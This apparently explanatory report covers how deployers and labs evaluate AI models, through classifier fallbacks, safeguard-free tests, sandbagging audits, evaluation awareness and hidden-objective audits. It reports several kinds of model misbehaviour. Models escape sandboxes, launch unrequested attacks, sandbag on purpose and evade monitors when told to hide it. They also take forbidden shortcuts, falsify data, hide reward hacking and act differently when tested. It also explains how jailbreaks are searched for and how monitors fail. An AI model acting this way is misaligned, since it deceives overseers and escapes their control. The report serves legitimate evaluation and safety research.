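Several organisations ran into this problem in June. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports so many refusals on biology and cybersecurity questions that the company used Opus 4.8 as a fallback. Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, depended heavily on how refusals were counted. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, a review of the independent tests, gives a score of 93.18 per cent with fallback answers included, which put Fable 5 in second place. With refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56 per cent and came 94th. Correct answers from Opus account for the gap of nearly 38 points, so at least that share of the questions must have gone to the fallback. Vals AI's overall index barely moved, from 75.14 to 74.92 per cent.

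On ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, every Fable 5 run fell back to Opus 4.8. The result listed for Fable 5 therefore at least partly measures Opus 4.8, and there are no unaffected runs to compare it with. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on a combination of ten tests, recorded fallbacks on about 8 per cent of tasks and published a score that includes both models' results.

Agents' Last Exam, which tests AI agents on long, multi-step tasks, reports separate results for the tasks Fable 5 handled alone and those where Opus took over. Telling them apart required searching the logs, because the system recorded each switch there and not in the answer. Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it handled alone. The pass rate was 17.6 per cent when Opus took over and 22.0 per cent overall. These rates imply that Opus took over about 15 per cent of tasks. Yet the paper reports that Fable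 5 refused about 35 per cent, which would have given an overall rate of 21.0 per cent. The two shares may count different things, or one of the figures may be wrong.

Vals AI's results for Fable 5.1, published in September, include a more extreme case. On SRE Bench, 195 of 262 tasks involved a fallback. The score was 22.90 per cent (60 tasks solved) with those tasks included and 10.69 per cent (28 solved) if they counted as failures.

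| SRE Bench tasks | Number | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 alone | 67 | 28 | 42% |
| With help from a fallback model | 195 | 32 | 16% |
| All | 262 | 60 | 23% |

The classifiers determined which tasks went to Fable 5.1 and which went to its fallbacks, and the blocked tasks may have been harder. The table therefore doesn't show that Fable 5.1 is more than twice as good as its fallbacks. Without the classifiers, Fable 5.1 would have solved between 28 and 223 of the 262 tasks (11 to 85 per cent), assuming it still solved the 28 it solved with them.

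Fallbacks also occurred on tests with no obvious connection to hacking or biology. Counting them as failures lowered Fable 5.1's score on Legal Research Bench from 55.29 to 54.33 per cent. An insurer that uses the model to read contracts and court papers may therefore see some fallbacks too.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because it did not want to hand over its private questions. Anthropic requires all traffic on these models to be retained for 30 days. The same rule would apply to the insurer's claim files. Anthropic says it does not train on the retained data.

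#### The same tests after the July change

Mercor, a company that publishes tests of professional work, ran them on the June version of Fable 5 and again after the redeployment. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the score on APEX-SWE, its software engineering test, fell by about 10 points to 54.8 per cent.

| Test | June version | July version |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, connecting systems | 61.33% | 59.33% |
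| APEX-SWE, diagnosing faults from records of a running system | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| APEX-Agents, professional services tasks | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Almost all of the loss was in diagnosing faults, which fits Anthropic's warning about debugging. The APEX-SWE percentages are all consistent with 300 runs of each kind. A 19-point fall is far too large to be chance if those runs were independent, and is still unlikely to be chance if they were three attempts at each of 100 tasks.

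Mercor does not report how many tasks fell back, but the formula gives a rough estimate. The two June figures average 65.5 per cent, and Opus 4.8 scored 45.3 on the same test. If Opus also scored 45.3 on the blocked tasks, and the June version had no fallbacks, the share of tasks that fell back in July would be (65.5 − 54.8) / (65.5 − 45.3), or 53 per cent. Both assumptions are doubtful, because Opus may do better or worse on the blocked tasks than on the rest, and some requests had probably fallen back in June too. Finding the actual share would require a log of each run.

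A deployer that had tested the assistant in June and read that the cybersecurity rules had changed might not have thought the change was relevant to debugging. If claims work resembles Mercor's professional services tasks, an insurer would probably not have noticed any difference.

Later versions seem to have removed some of these false alarms. In a small benchmark by Ruby on Rails (2026), one task was worded like a security test report. Fable 5 failed all three attempts, while Fable 5.1 fixed every problem in the report. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, Fable 5 fell back in 20.9 per cent of trials, according to the software vendor Verdent, which cites Anthropic's system card. Vals AI later found 23 fallbacks in 267 tasks for Fable 5.1, or 8.6 per cent. Anthropic and Vals AI may have used different settings, so changes to the classifiers may not explain the whole drop.

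### Tests with the classifiers switched off

To learn what a model can do without its safeguards, a tester needs a version that lacks them. Providers have such versions and give some outside testers access. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 to measure the underlying model's abilities and Fable 5 to measure what the public would experience.

Even with the classifiers removed, the model's own training can still make it refuse. Anthropic therefore ran the biology tests that were prone to refusals on an earlier "helpful-only" version, which lacked the training against harmful answers. This version still considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of risky tasks, though Anthropic thought the effect was too small to change its conclusions. Unlike a filter, a model's own tendency to withhold ability can't simply be switched off.

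Tests of this kind also measure what a model will do when nothing stops it. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. Most scenarios could be solved only by escaping the sandbox. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. Behaviour can therefore change greatly between versions sold under almost the same name.

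The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs similar experiments. In July 2026, it ran AI agents 122 times with classifiers off. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, spread across 10 runs, or 8 per cent of the total. With so few runs, the underlying rate of affected runs could be about 4 to 15 per cent.

In September, the institute reported on a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra without OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

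An insurer cannot apply the 29.2 per cent figure to its claim files, where the model has a different task and different tools. But the result is evidence of a risk that the insurer's own tests could not reveal. If the insurer gave the assistant access to its network and the provider's classifiers failed, the model might take harmful actions that nobody had asked for. That risk is a reason to limit the assistant's permissions, whatever the results of the 3,000 test prompts.

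### Whether the served system is all that matters

To measure ordinary quality, a deployer needs to test only the system it sells, not what the model could do without safeguards. The insurer's customers receive whatever answers the API returns, including those from Opus. If the insurer tests with the same fallback settings as its product, it measures the error rate that affects claims. A score for Mythos 5 would be less useful because the insurer cannot buy Mythos 5 for this purpose. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* makes the same point about scores taken without classifiers.

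The reply holds only if the safeguards stay as they were in the test. In July they changed while the name "Fable 5" stayed the same, and a customer's earlier test of debugging immediately became misleading. The insurer can protect itself by recording the share of requests that fall back to Opus, both in its test and in use. Suppose that share rises from 5 per cent in the test to 30 per cent in use. If Fable 5 scores 80 and Opus scores 60, the average score falls from 79 to 74. Detecting a five-point fall by grading alone takes about 1,100 answers before the change and 1,100 after, as with memorised test questions. Counting model names in the usage records would reveal the change within a few dozen claims.

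Safeguards also make mistakes that may not show up in a test of average quality. If they block every claim with a toxicology report, and 1 per cent of claims have one, the average hardly changes, but those claimants always get the weaker model or no answer. The fallback can also fail, because Bricken and colleagues explain that the API returns a refusal if the fallback model is overloaded or the customer has used up its allowance. A storm that brings in thousands of claims at once could cause failures that never appeared in testing.

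The reply is weakest when someone gets past the safeguards, because the abilities the safeguards blocked then become part of what the deployer offers. The Amazon case was a mild example. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 and two other companies' models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the technique had not unlocked anything unique to Mythos 5. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, though it says the US government's testers agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong.

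Before launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a prompt that bypasses the safeguards on a range of requests, and found none. This is better evidence than 1,000 hours of ordinary use because the testers were trying to cause a failure. But it does not establish that the next attacker will fail, since they may try something new. The UK institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief testing period, and Anthropic accepts that preventing all of them is probably impossible.

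The insurer's risk depends on what its assistant can do. If the assistant only recommends whether to pay a claim, a fraudster who bypasses the classifiers gets the use of a capable chatbot that the insurer pays for. If it can run code on the insurer's machines, he may be able to use the model's hacking skills inside the network. The insurer then needs to know what the underlying model can do without safeguards, and has to get that information from the provider or from testers who have used the model that way.

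### Which model answered

The usage record is the easiest way to find out which model answered, but it comes from the provider. An independent check has to rely on the answers. Grading them for correctness is slow, because detecting even a 20-point gap in accuracy takes about 80 graded answers from each model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, propose comparing the wording instead. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the service under test and to a reference copy of the model, then asks whether both sets of answers could have come from the same source. One of their tests measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same character. If *x* and *x*′ are answers from the service, *y* and *y*′ are answers from the reference, and *k* is this similarity, the test calculates

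*D*² = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*).

If both sets come from the same model, answers resemble each other as much across the sets as within them, and *D*² is close to zero. The tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate *D*² each time to see how large it gets by chance. Software does all of this, so nobody has to judge whether an answer is right.

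The test detected a typical alteration about 77 per cent of the time, with an average of only ten samples per prompt. Gao and colleagues tried it on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open-weight Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. The test cannot show why they differed; a company may have compressed the model to save money, changed its settings or served another model.

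Occasional substitution is much harder to detect than a complete switch. If a random share *f* of answers comes from another model, *D*² is multiplied by *f*², so the number of samples needed is roughly proportional to 1/*f*². A share of 30 per cent takes about 11 times as many samples as a complete switch, and a share of 5 per cent about 400 times as many. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tests based on text alone struggle with subtle or randomised substitution. Token probabilities gave stronger evidence, where customers could get them.

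Safeguard classifiers select requests by their content, which helps the tester. If every claim with a toxicology report goes to Opus, the insurer can send one such file repeatedly and compare the answers with those of Opus requested under its own name. Nearly all of those requests would go to Opus, so a modest number of samples should be enough to detect the rerouting. It would be harder to detect in a random mixture of all claims, because a smaller share would go to Opus.

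Testers of a closed model also have no published weights to use as a reference. The insurer can save Fable 5's answers from the first day and compare later answers with them, which would reveal a change but not its cause. This comparison would not have exposed the hidden safeguard of June 2026, because the safeguard was there from the first day. Exposing it would have required answers from the same weights with the safeguard turned off, and Anthropic controlled whether it was on.

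## A blind test for models that hide their ability

Safeguard classifiers hide some of a model's abilities from customers, but a model could also hide an ability by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose the insurer wants its assistant to run code on company machines, and first tests whether the model can break into a practice network. If the model fails, the insurer may decide that the access is safe, but a model that is able to break in would also fail if it held back.

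Sandbagging matters less for the everyday quality of claims work, because if the assistant does equally badly in the test and in use, the test has measured what customers will get. The insurer has a problem when the model can later do more than it showed in the test.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic examined whether testers can tell a sandbagging model from an honest one. They used an audit game, an experiment in which one team builds models, some with hidden properties, and another team tries to find out which ones have them.

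### The rules of the game

The builders, a team of three or four people, prepared five models and chose the tests, which covered everyday reasoning, programming, graduate-level science, hacking exercises, and noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent. The testers, a team of the same size, had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests. A referee enforced the rules and judged the evidence.

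Each sandbagging model had a secret key that restored its ability. With the key, it had to score at least ten percentage points higher on at least one test, and the difference had to be statistically significant. The key contained no help with the task, so the higher score showed that the model already had the ability. Honest models could score at most five points below the models they were made from. The builders could give any model harmless quirks, such as switching languages while reasoning, so the testers could not win by accusing every model that seemed odd.

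The testers had the models' weights and a small model they knew to be honest, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for comparison. They were not allowed to compare the five suspects with each other, because a real evaluator often has only one model to examine. To win, they had to meet three conditions:

- They gave every sandbagging model at least a 90 per cent probability of sandbagging.
- They gave every honest model a probability of at most 50 per cent.
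- The referee scored their evidence for each accusation at least 4 out of 7 for clarity.

In the first round, the testers had 160 person-hours. They could read answers, try different prompts and inspect the models' activations, but not train the models. In the second round, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They did not learn their first-round results between rounds.

### The results

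| Model | What it was | Testers' probability of sandbagging, first round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on the hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The testers classified one of the five models correctly in the first round (Oak) and two in the second (Cedar and Maple). Accusing all five would also have given two correct answers, and accusing none would have given three. The testers were probably less sure than their percentages suggest. Taylor and colleagues think the testers exaggerated to meet the thresholds for winning, and two of the second-round figures are one point below the 50 per cent limit.

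#### What the answers gave away

In the first round, the testers relied mainly on the models' outputs. Cedar hid its ability more widely than any other model, but the testers found nothing suspicious in its answers and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

The testers did find suspicious signs in the honest models. An AI agent helping to read the transcripts noted that Baobab had scored 49.9 per cent on the science questions, and suggested that a score so close to half might be deliberate. Yew was a copy of the trusted Llama model, with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger. The testers therefore expected Yew to do better than the small model, and when it didn't, they took this as a sign of sandbagging.

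The testers also tried including worked examples and using sixteen system prompts, some of which had nothing to do with the task, such as Bible verses. They hoped the right prompt would improve a sandbagging model much more than an honest one. But Cedar improved less than Yew or the trusted model. Different honest models also responded to different prompts, so the trusted model was a poor guide to how an honest model would normally respond.

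Even the correct accusation had weak support. The testers suspected Oak because one prompt had raised its score on the hacking exercises by eight points, which meant solving about six more of the 78 exercises. With so many prompts tried, the best one will often score several points higher by luck.

Asking the models about themselves and trying to get around their training did not help either. After the game, Taylor and colleagues confirmed that sandbagging models gave incriminating answers no more often than models that were not sandbagging.

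Probes for signs of deception in a model's activations gave high readings for Cedar on many tests, a useful clue that a customer of GPT-6 Astra could not have obtained. But similar probes also reacted to harmless habits, such as Baobab's overuse of double negatives, so the testers did not trust them enough to change their verdict.

#### Why false accusations matter

A tester who accuses every model of sandbagging will never miss one that does it, but won't help anyone choose between them. In this game, the false accusations made the miss worse, because an insurer that followed the testers' advice would have rejected three honest models and bought Cedar, the sandbagging model they missed.

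False accusations would also weaken later warnings. If a provider delayed a release over an alarm and found nothing wrong, it would have less reason to delay the next time. And if most honest models set off the alarm, it can't support a claim that a particular model is hiding something, even when the claim is true.

The testers had done better in a practice game with five simpler models and 40 person-hours. By reading transcripts, they caught one of the two sandbagging models, and they accused none of the honest ones. Output tests can therefore catch a model that hides its ability clumsily. But Cedar's results show that these tests can fail completely when the builders take more care, so a tester who finds nothing can't tell whether the model is honest or hiding its ability.

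### Training on one correct answer

In the second round, the testers chose a task that a suspect model had done poorly on and got a correct worked answer from a stronger model. They trained the suspect model on that single answer many times, retested it, and kept the version with the highest score.

On every test they tried, this training raised Cedar's score above the level its secret key produced. The rise on each test also roughly matched the amount of ability Cedar was hiding. The testers ran out of time before they could train any model on the hacking exercises, so they did not detect that Oak was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on those exercises after the game, and its score rose by 35 points. They concluded that one correct demonstration fully restored the performance of both sandbagging models.

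However, the same training raised some honest models' scores. Let *h* be the ability a model was hiding and *b* the ordinary benefit of training. The tester sees only

rise in score = *h* + *b*.

For an honest model, *h* is zero but *b* may be above zero. Baobab gained ten points on the science questions, and the trusted model gained ten on some reasoning tasks. Keeping the best of several versions also inflates *b* slightly. On noughts and crosses, the opponent always played the same way, so most models reached nearly 100 per cent after training because they could repeat the winning moves from the demonstration.

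Oak's secret key raised its score on the hacking exercises by only 13 points. A tester who took the full 35 points as hidden ability would have overestimated that ability almost threefold.

Restoring an ability is therefore easier than proving that a model was hiding it. An insurer that wants to know whether the assistant could break into its network needs only the score after training, because the risk is the same whether the model was sandbagging or just needed an example. Accusing a provider of selling a deceptive model requires separating *h* from *b*, and the game did not produce a reliable way to do that.

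The training also has to use the right task. Cedar gained 17 points on the hacking exercises after training on one science demonstration, but training Oak on reasoning or programming did not raise its hacking score. Because Oak did not improve, the testers lowered their suspicion of it from 93 to 49 per cent, and this incomplete check led them to clear a model they had rightly suspected. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not raise any model's score.

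#### Which deployers can do this

An insurer that runs an open-weight model can train a copy, test it and then delete it. An insurer that uses such a model through a host that offers fine-tuning can do much the same. Customers of GPT-6 Astra can't fine-tune it, and training another OpenAI model would reveal little about Astra.

The insurer also needs a correct demonstration. For claims work, it has thousands of files that experienced handlers have already decided, but for hacking it would have to ask a specialist. Taylor and colleagues add that a demonstration written by another model could disrupt how a reasoning model works through problems and might lower its score. Long, open-ended tasks may have no clearly correct answer to train on.

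### When the supervisor is weaker than the model

Ryd and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when few reliable answers are available. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* describes their experiment, a collaboration between the MATS research programme, Redwood Research, the University of Oxford and Anthropic. One team trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to give plausible wrong answers when its system prompt told it to, and it did so up to 90 per cent of the time. The other team had to recover the model's ability in mathematics, science and programming.

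The second team used two weaker models as supervisors, GPT-4o-mini ("weak") and Llama 3.1-8B ("very weak"). The team also had ten answers it knew were correct. It tried supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers) and reinforcement learning, in which the supervisor rewarded answers it judged to be good.

| Training | Share of full ability recovered |
|---|---|
| Imitating the weak supervisor's answers | 85–94% |
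| Imitating the very weak supervisor's answers, mathematics | 40% |
| Imitating the ten correct answers | 83–99% |
| Rewards alone | Almost no gain on mathematics |
| Imitation first, then rewards | 88–99% |

Rewards alone failed because the model learned to write convincing wrong answers that fooled its supervisor. When the team rewarded it only on the ten problems with known answers, it so rarely gave a correct answer that there was nothing to reward. Imitation led the model to give more correct answers, which rewards could then strengthen.

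The result with ten correct answers is the most useful to the insurer, because its handlers can check ten claim decisions in under two hours. The weak supervisors matter more to a company that uses a model for work its staff can't judge.

The method depends on the model not knowing when it is in training. When the researchers let the sandbagging model tell training from use, the share recovered with the very weak supervisor fell from 88 to 36 per cent in mathematics and from 99 to 60 per cent in science. In some runs, the model learned to answer correctly during training but kept sandbagging in use. An insurer that trains and retests a copy should therefore use the same system prompt, file format and tools as in its product.

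### How far these results reach

The audit game covered ten models over two games, with one team of testers. Restoring the ability of two sandbagging models out of two is consistent with a method that fails on up to 78 per cent of such models, by the formula used for the insurer's clean results. Both models in the main game also came from the same base, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Another team might have caught Oak by dividing its time differently. Taylor and colleagues say the game can't provide detection rates and present it as a way to expose weaknesses in the methods.

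In both studies, researchers deliberately trained models to sandbag. That could make the sandbagging harder to find than if it arose by itself, because the model doesn't have to work out when and how to underperform, so its written reasoning contains no trace of that planning. It could also make the sandbagging easier to remove, because a habit added in a short period of training may be shallow, whereas a model that underperforms to achieve some goal might resist attempts to restore its ability. Neither study can show which effect is stronger. The tasks in Ryd and colleagues' study were also short, and a long project would give a model many more chances to make a damaging mistake that looks innocent.

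### Models that recognise a test

A model that sandbags only during tests has to recognise when it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. The simplest way to measure this is to have another model read the tested model's written reasoning and count how often it mentions that it may be in a test.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives rates from two very different settings. In the first, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continued 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to earlier models. Both picked up each task at the same point, and another model simulated the tools. In the second, the evaluation company Apollo Research put Astra in six scenarios designed to elicit deception or sabotage.

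Anthropic also examines the model's internal state. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with tools for reading that state reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a specific choice.

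| Model | Setting | Share with signs of awareness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated work based on real tasks, written reasoning | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated work based on real tasks, written reasoning | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's scenarios, written reasoning | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's scenarios, written reasoning | 41.1%, or 50.6% at the highest reasoning effort |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's audits, internal state | 32% |
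| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's audits, internal state | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic's audits, internal state | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's audits, internal state | 43% |

OpenAI and Anthropic used different scenarios and counted different things, so these figures don't show whose models are more aware. Comparisons within one setting are more informative, and in each the newest model has the highest rate.

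The trend extends to Chinese companies. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found evaluation awareness in models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within months.

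#### Awareness that leaves no words

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. According to Anthropic's system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than its predecessor, but other analyses suggested that it could still often tell them from real use. Anthropic likewise describes Mythos 5's test awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized".

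Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra can solve half of the competition mathematics problems that take people 30.9 minutes. The equivalent figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that Astra's figure may be too high if the problems were in its training data. If the figure is roughly right, Astra could easily recognise an obvious test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

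#### What awareness changes

A model that often recognizes when it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently in tests. Anthropic found that this awareness had only modest effects on Opus 4.8's behaviour. Cheema objects that the later system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little indication of how large the effect is, or even whether awareness makes the model behave better or worse.

One way to check whether a model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested is to tell it that it is. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this by adding a line to a prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark. On a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57 and 53 per cent. The author calls the work, which took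 only a couple of days, very tentative. If the result holds, a tester who made it obvious that Fable 5.2 was in a benchmark would greatly underestimate how often it cheats.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which OpenAI cites in a post on how it measures alignment. They compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in real coding work. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real cases. Yet all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

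Hsu and Arnesen argue that the models' guesses about the test's purpose mattered more than their awareness that they were being tested. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, it succeeded 22.8 per cent of the time, perhaps because it took the warning for one of those instructions. The real cases only roughly matched the test cases, so part of the gap may have another cause.

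A model can also mistake a real environment for a test. In the UK institute's simulated hacking exercises, Astra often considered that its surroundings might not be real, and the institute could not tell how much this influenced its attacks. If Astra attacked only targets it correctly believed were fake, the 29.2 per cent rate from those exercises would be much weaker evidence of real-world danger. But the institute notes that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before taking unauthorised actions in it.

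### Astra's sandbagging under instruction

OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra can sandbag without getting caught by telling it to do so. On 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, the instruction reduced Astra's accuracy from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. Another model, acting as a monitor, then read Astra's reasoning without seeing the instruction and looked for signs of deliberate failure.

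Telling Astra about the monitor, without asking it to hide what it was doing, made little difference to how often the monitor caught it. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11 per cent of its deliberate wrong answers. Under the same instructions, the monitor caught nearly 100 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's. On 50 programming tasks, the monitor caught none of Astra's deliberate failures.

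OpenAI also tried the first layer of the monitoring system it uses in practice, which has access to the model's actions and answers as well as its reasoning. This layer caught almost none of the deliberate failures on the multiple-choice questions, whatever instructions Astra was given. On the programming tasks, it caught fewer than half of the deliberate failures when Astra was not told to hide them, and 2.1 per cent when Astra was told to. OpenAI concludes that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

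A monitor with a low detection rate per question can still raise several alarms over a whole test. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test fell by 15.9 points, or about 64 questions out of 400. A monitor that caught 10 per cent of those would raise about six alarms. How seriously to take them depends on how many an honest model would set off. There would have been no alarms on the programming tasks.

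#### Ability and inclination

These results show what Astra can do when instructed, but they don't establish how it behaves unprompted. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the findings come largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade its monitors, and that overall Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The evidence about unprompted behaviour is more reassuring, but awareness of being tested weakens it. In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo had only three days, and it believes Astra's low rates of misbehaviour are weak evidence of its real tendencies because the model so often recognised a test. In the simulated coding work, Astra had 53 per cent fewer serious violations than Sol. When OpenAI counted only tasks where neither model mentioned a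 test, the reduction was about 57 per cent. This is some evidence that stated awareness did not cause the improvement, but it can't rule out awareness that the models didn't write down.

In another experiment, Astra's behaviour was partly instructed and partly unprompted. OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy computer system, and in some runs added that a monitor was reading its reasoning. OpenAI did not ask Astra to hide anything, but in those runs Astra wrote much less reasoning, and the monitor missed some attacks that it would otherwise have caught. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack.

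The instructed results matter even if Astra never sandbags without being told to, because they limit how much a clean report from the monitor can prove. Suppose the insurer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a model is sandbagging on a test. If a monitor that would catch sandbagging 99 per cent of the time finds nothing, that chance falls to about 0.01 per cent. If the monitor would catch it only 11 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to about 0.9 per cent.

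An insurer would have less information than OpenAI's monitors. It would have to rely on the reasoning summaries the API returns, and the UK institute found that up to 80 per cent of these were missing in long simulated hacking tasks. Without the reasoning, a deliberate mistake can look identical to an honest one.

### Tests that look like ordinary work

A deployer can make realistic tests more easily than a laboratory can. Laboratories often test for rare and serious misconduct, so they invent situations that tempt the model into it. Infobae reports that, according to OpenAI, stronger models more easily detect synthetic data, inconsistent answers from simulated tools, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular reaction. The insurer mostly wants to know how the assistant handles claims, so it can use real claim files with the same instructions and tools as in its product.

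The rates for Astra fit this explanation. It mentioned being tested in 41.1 per cent of Apollo's invented scenarios, but in only 9.6 per cent of the simulations based on real work. The settings differed in other ways too, so realism may not explain the whole gap. Even the simulations were not perfectly realistic. A judge asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

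The insurer can easily lose this advantage. Files written from templates, claimants called "Test Person" and a payments tool that always returns the same answer would each reveal the test. The insurer can avoid this by running the assistant on live claims that handlers decide independently, because the model then receives the same files it would receive in use.

The insurer can also repeat peralice's experiment with its own files. It would run the 3,000 files once unchanged and once with a line saying they are part of a test, for about $600 in extra fees. Reviewers need to read only the files on which the recommendations differ, as they do after a model update. Some recommendations will differ by chance, so the insurer should also run the unchanged files a second time to measure how many do. If the added line makes no difference, the assistant may behave the same way whether or not it is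 being tested, or it may have treated every run as a test.

Realistic claim files don't help testers find an ability that claims work never requires. An assistant that could break into the insurer's network has no occasion to use that ability while reading a claim about burst pipes. To test for it, testers have to set up a hacking exercise, which the model may well recognise as a test.

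## A hidden objective, and audit teams with different access

A claims assistant could recommend the right payments and still pursue an aim it never mentions, such as steering claimants towards one repair firm. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors can discover such an aim. They trained a model to reward hack, which means getting high scores from the system that grades its answers without doing what its designers wanted, and then trained it to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all of them found the objective. The fourth could only query the model through an API, as the insurer does, and did not find it.

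This is close to a direct comparison of access levels, but it covers only one model and four teams. If access made no difference and exactly one team had to fail, the team with only an API would still have had a one in four chance of being the one that failed. The successful teams also had both the weights and the data, so we can't tell which of the two mattered. Testing that would require some teams with only the weights and others with only the data.

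The training data may have been unusually helpful in this case. Marks and colleagues had trained the model partly on documents that described the behaviour, so an auditor could find the answer by reading them. A provider's real training data would rarely contain a description of the model's hidden faults.

The main methods associated with the experiment need different access.

| Method | What the auditor does | Access needed |
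|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | Asks the model about its aims | Outputs only |
| Writing the user's turn | Has the model write a user's next message, which may reveal what it hides as an assistant | Control over the raw text the model receives |
| Sparse autoencoder | Breaks the model's activations into features that a person can label | Weights and activations |
| Search by meaning | Looks for training documents on a suspicious subject | Training data |

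*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that direct questions never revealed the objective under realistic conditions, but sparse autoencoders could recover it.

People cannot replay such a game once they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time, so Anthropic gave it to them in July 2025. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with chat, interpretability and data-search tools solved the game in 13 per cent of runs. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. Four independent runs would have a 43 per cent chance of at least one success, so pooling seems to have achieved little more than a few repeated attempts would. This may be because individual agents tended to fixate on their first ideas.

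The agents needed both interpretability tools and a search of the training data to do well. This supports the human teams' result but does not independently confirm it, because the agents investigated the same model and Anthropic had also used the game to develop them.

### What a view of the internals adds

A year before the experiment, Casper and colleagues had given reasons to expect white-box auditors to do better, one being that they can search for failures more efficiently. An auditor with the weights can calculate gradients, which show how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use them to search for inputs that produce a harmful answer. For some of the most effective attacks on closed models, attackers used this method to develop a prompt on an open-weight model and then tried it on the closed one. Such searches also find seemingly nonsensical strings that a person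 would be very unlikely to try.

An auditor can also alter the model's activations directly instead of looking for a prompt that has the same effect. If the model still behaves well, the auditor has more reason to expect it to withstand ordinary prompts. Most of the evidence Casper and colleagues cite for this comes from image-processing models, so it may apply less well to a claims assistant.

Interpretability might provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may adapt its answers to a user's politics. A tester who can only query the model can collect cases in which it doesn't. An auditor with access to the activations can also train a classifier to detect the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, the model may not represent the information it would need to show this bias. The insurer could ask an auditor to run the same check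 for a claimant's ethnicity. However, a better classifier might succeed where the first one failed, and a successful classifier would show only that the model represents the information, not that it uses it.

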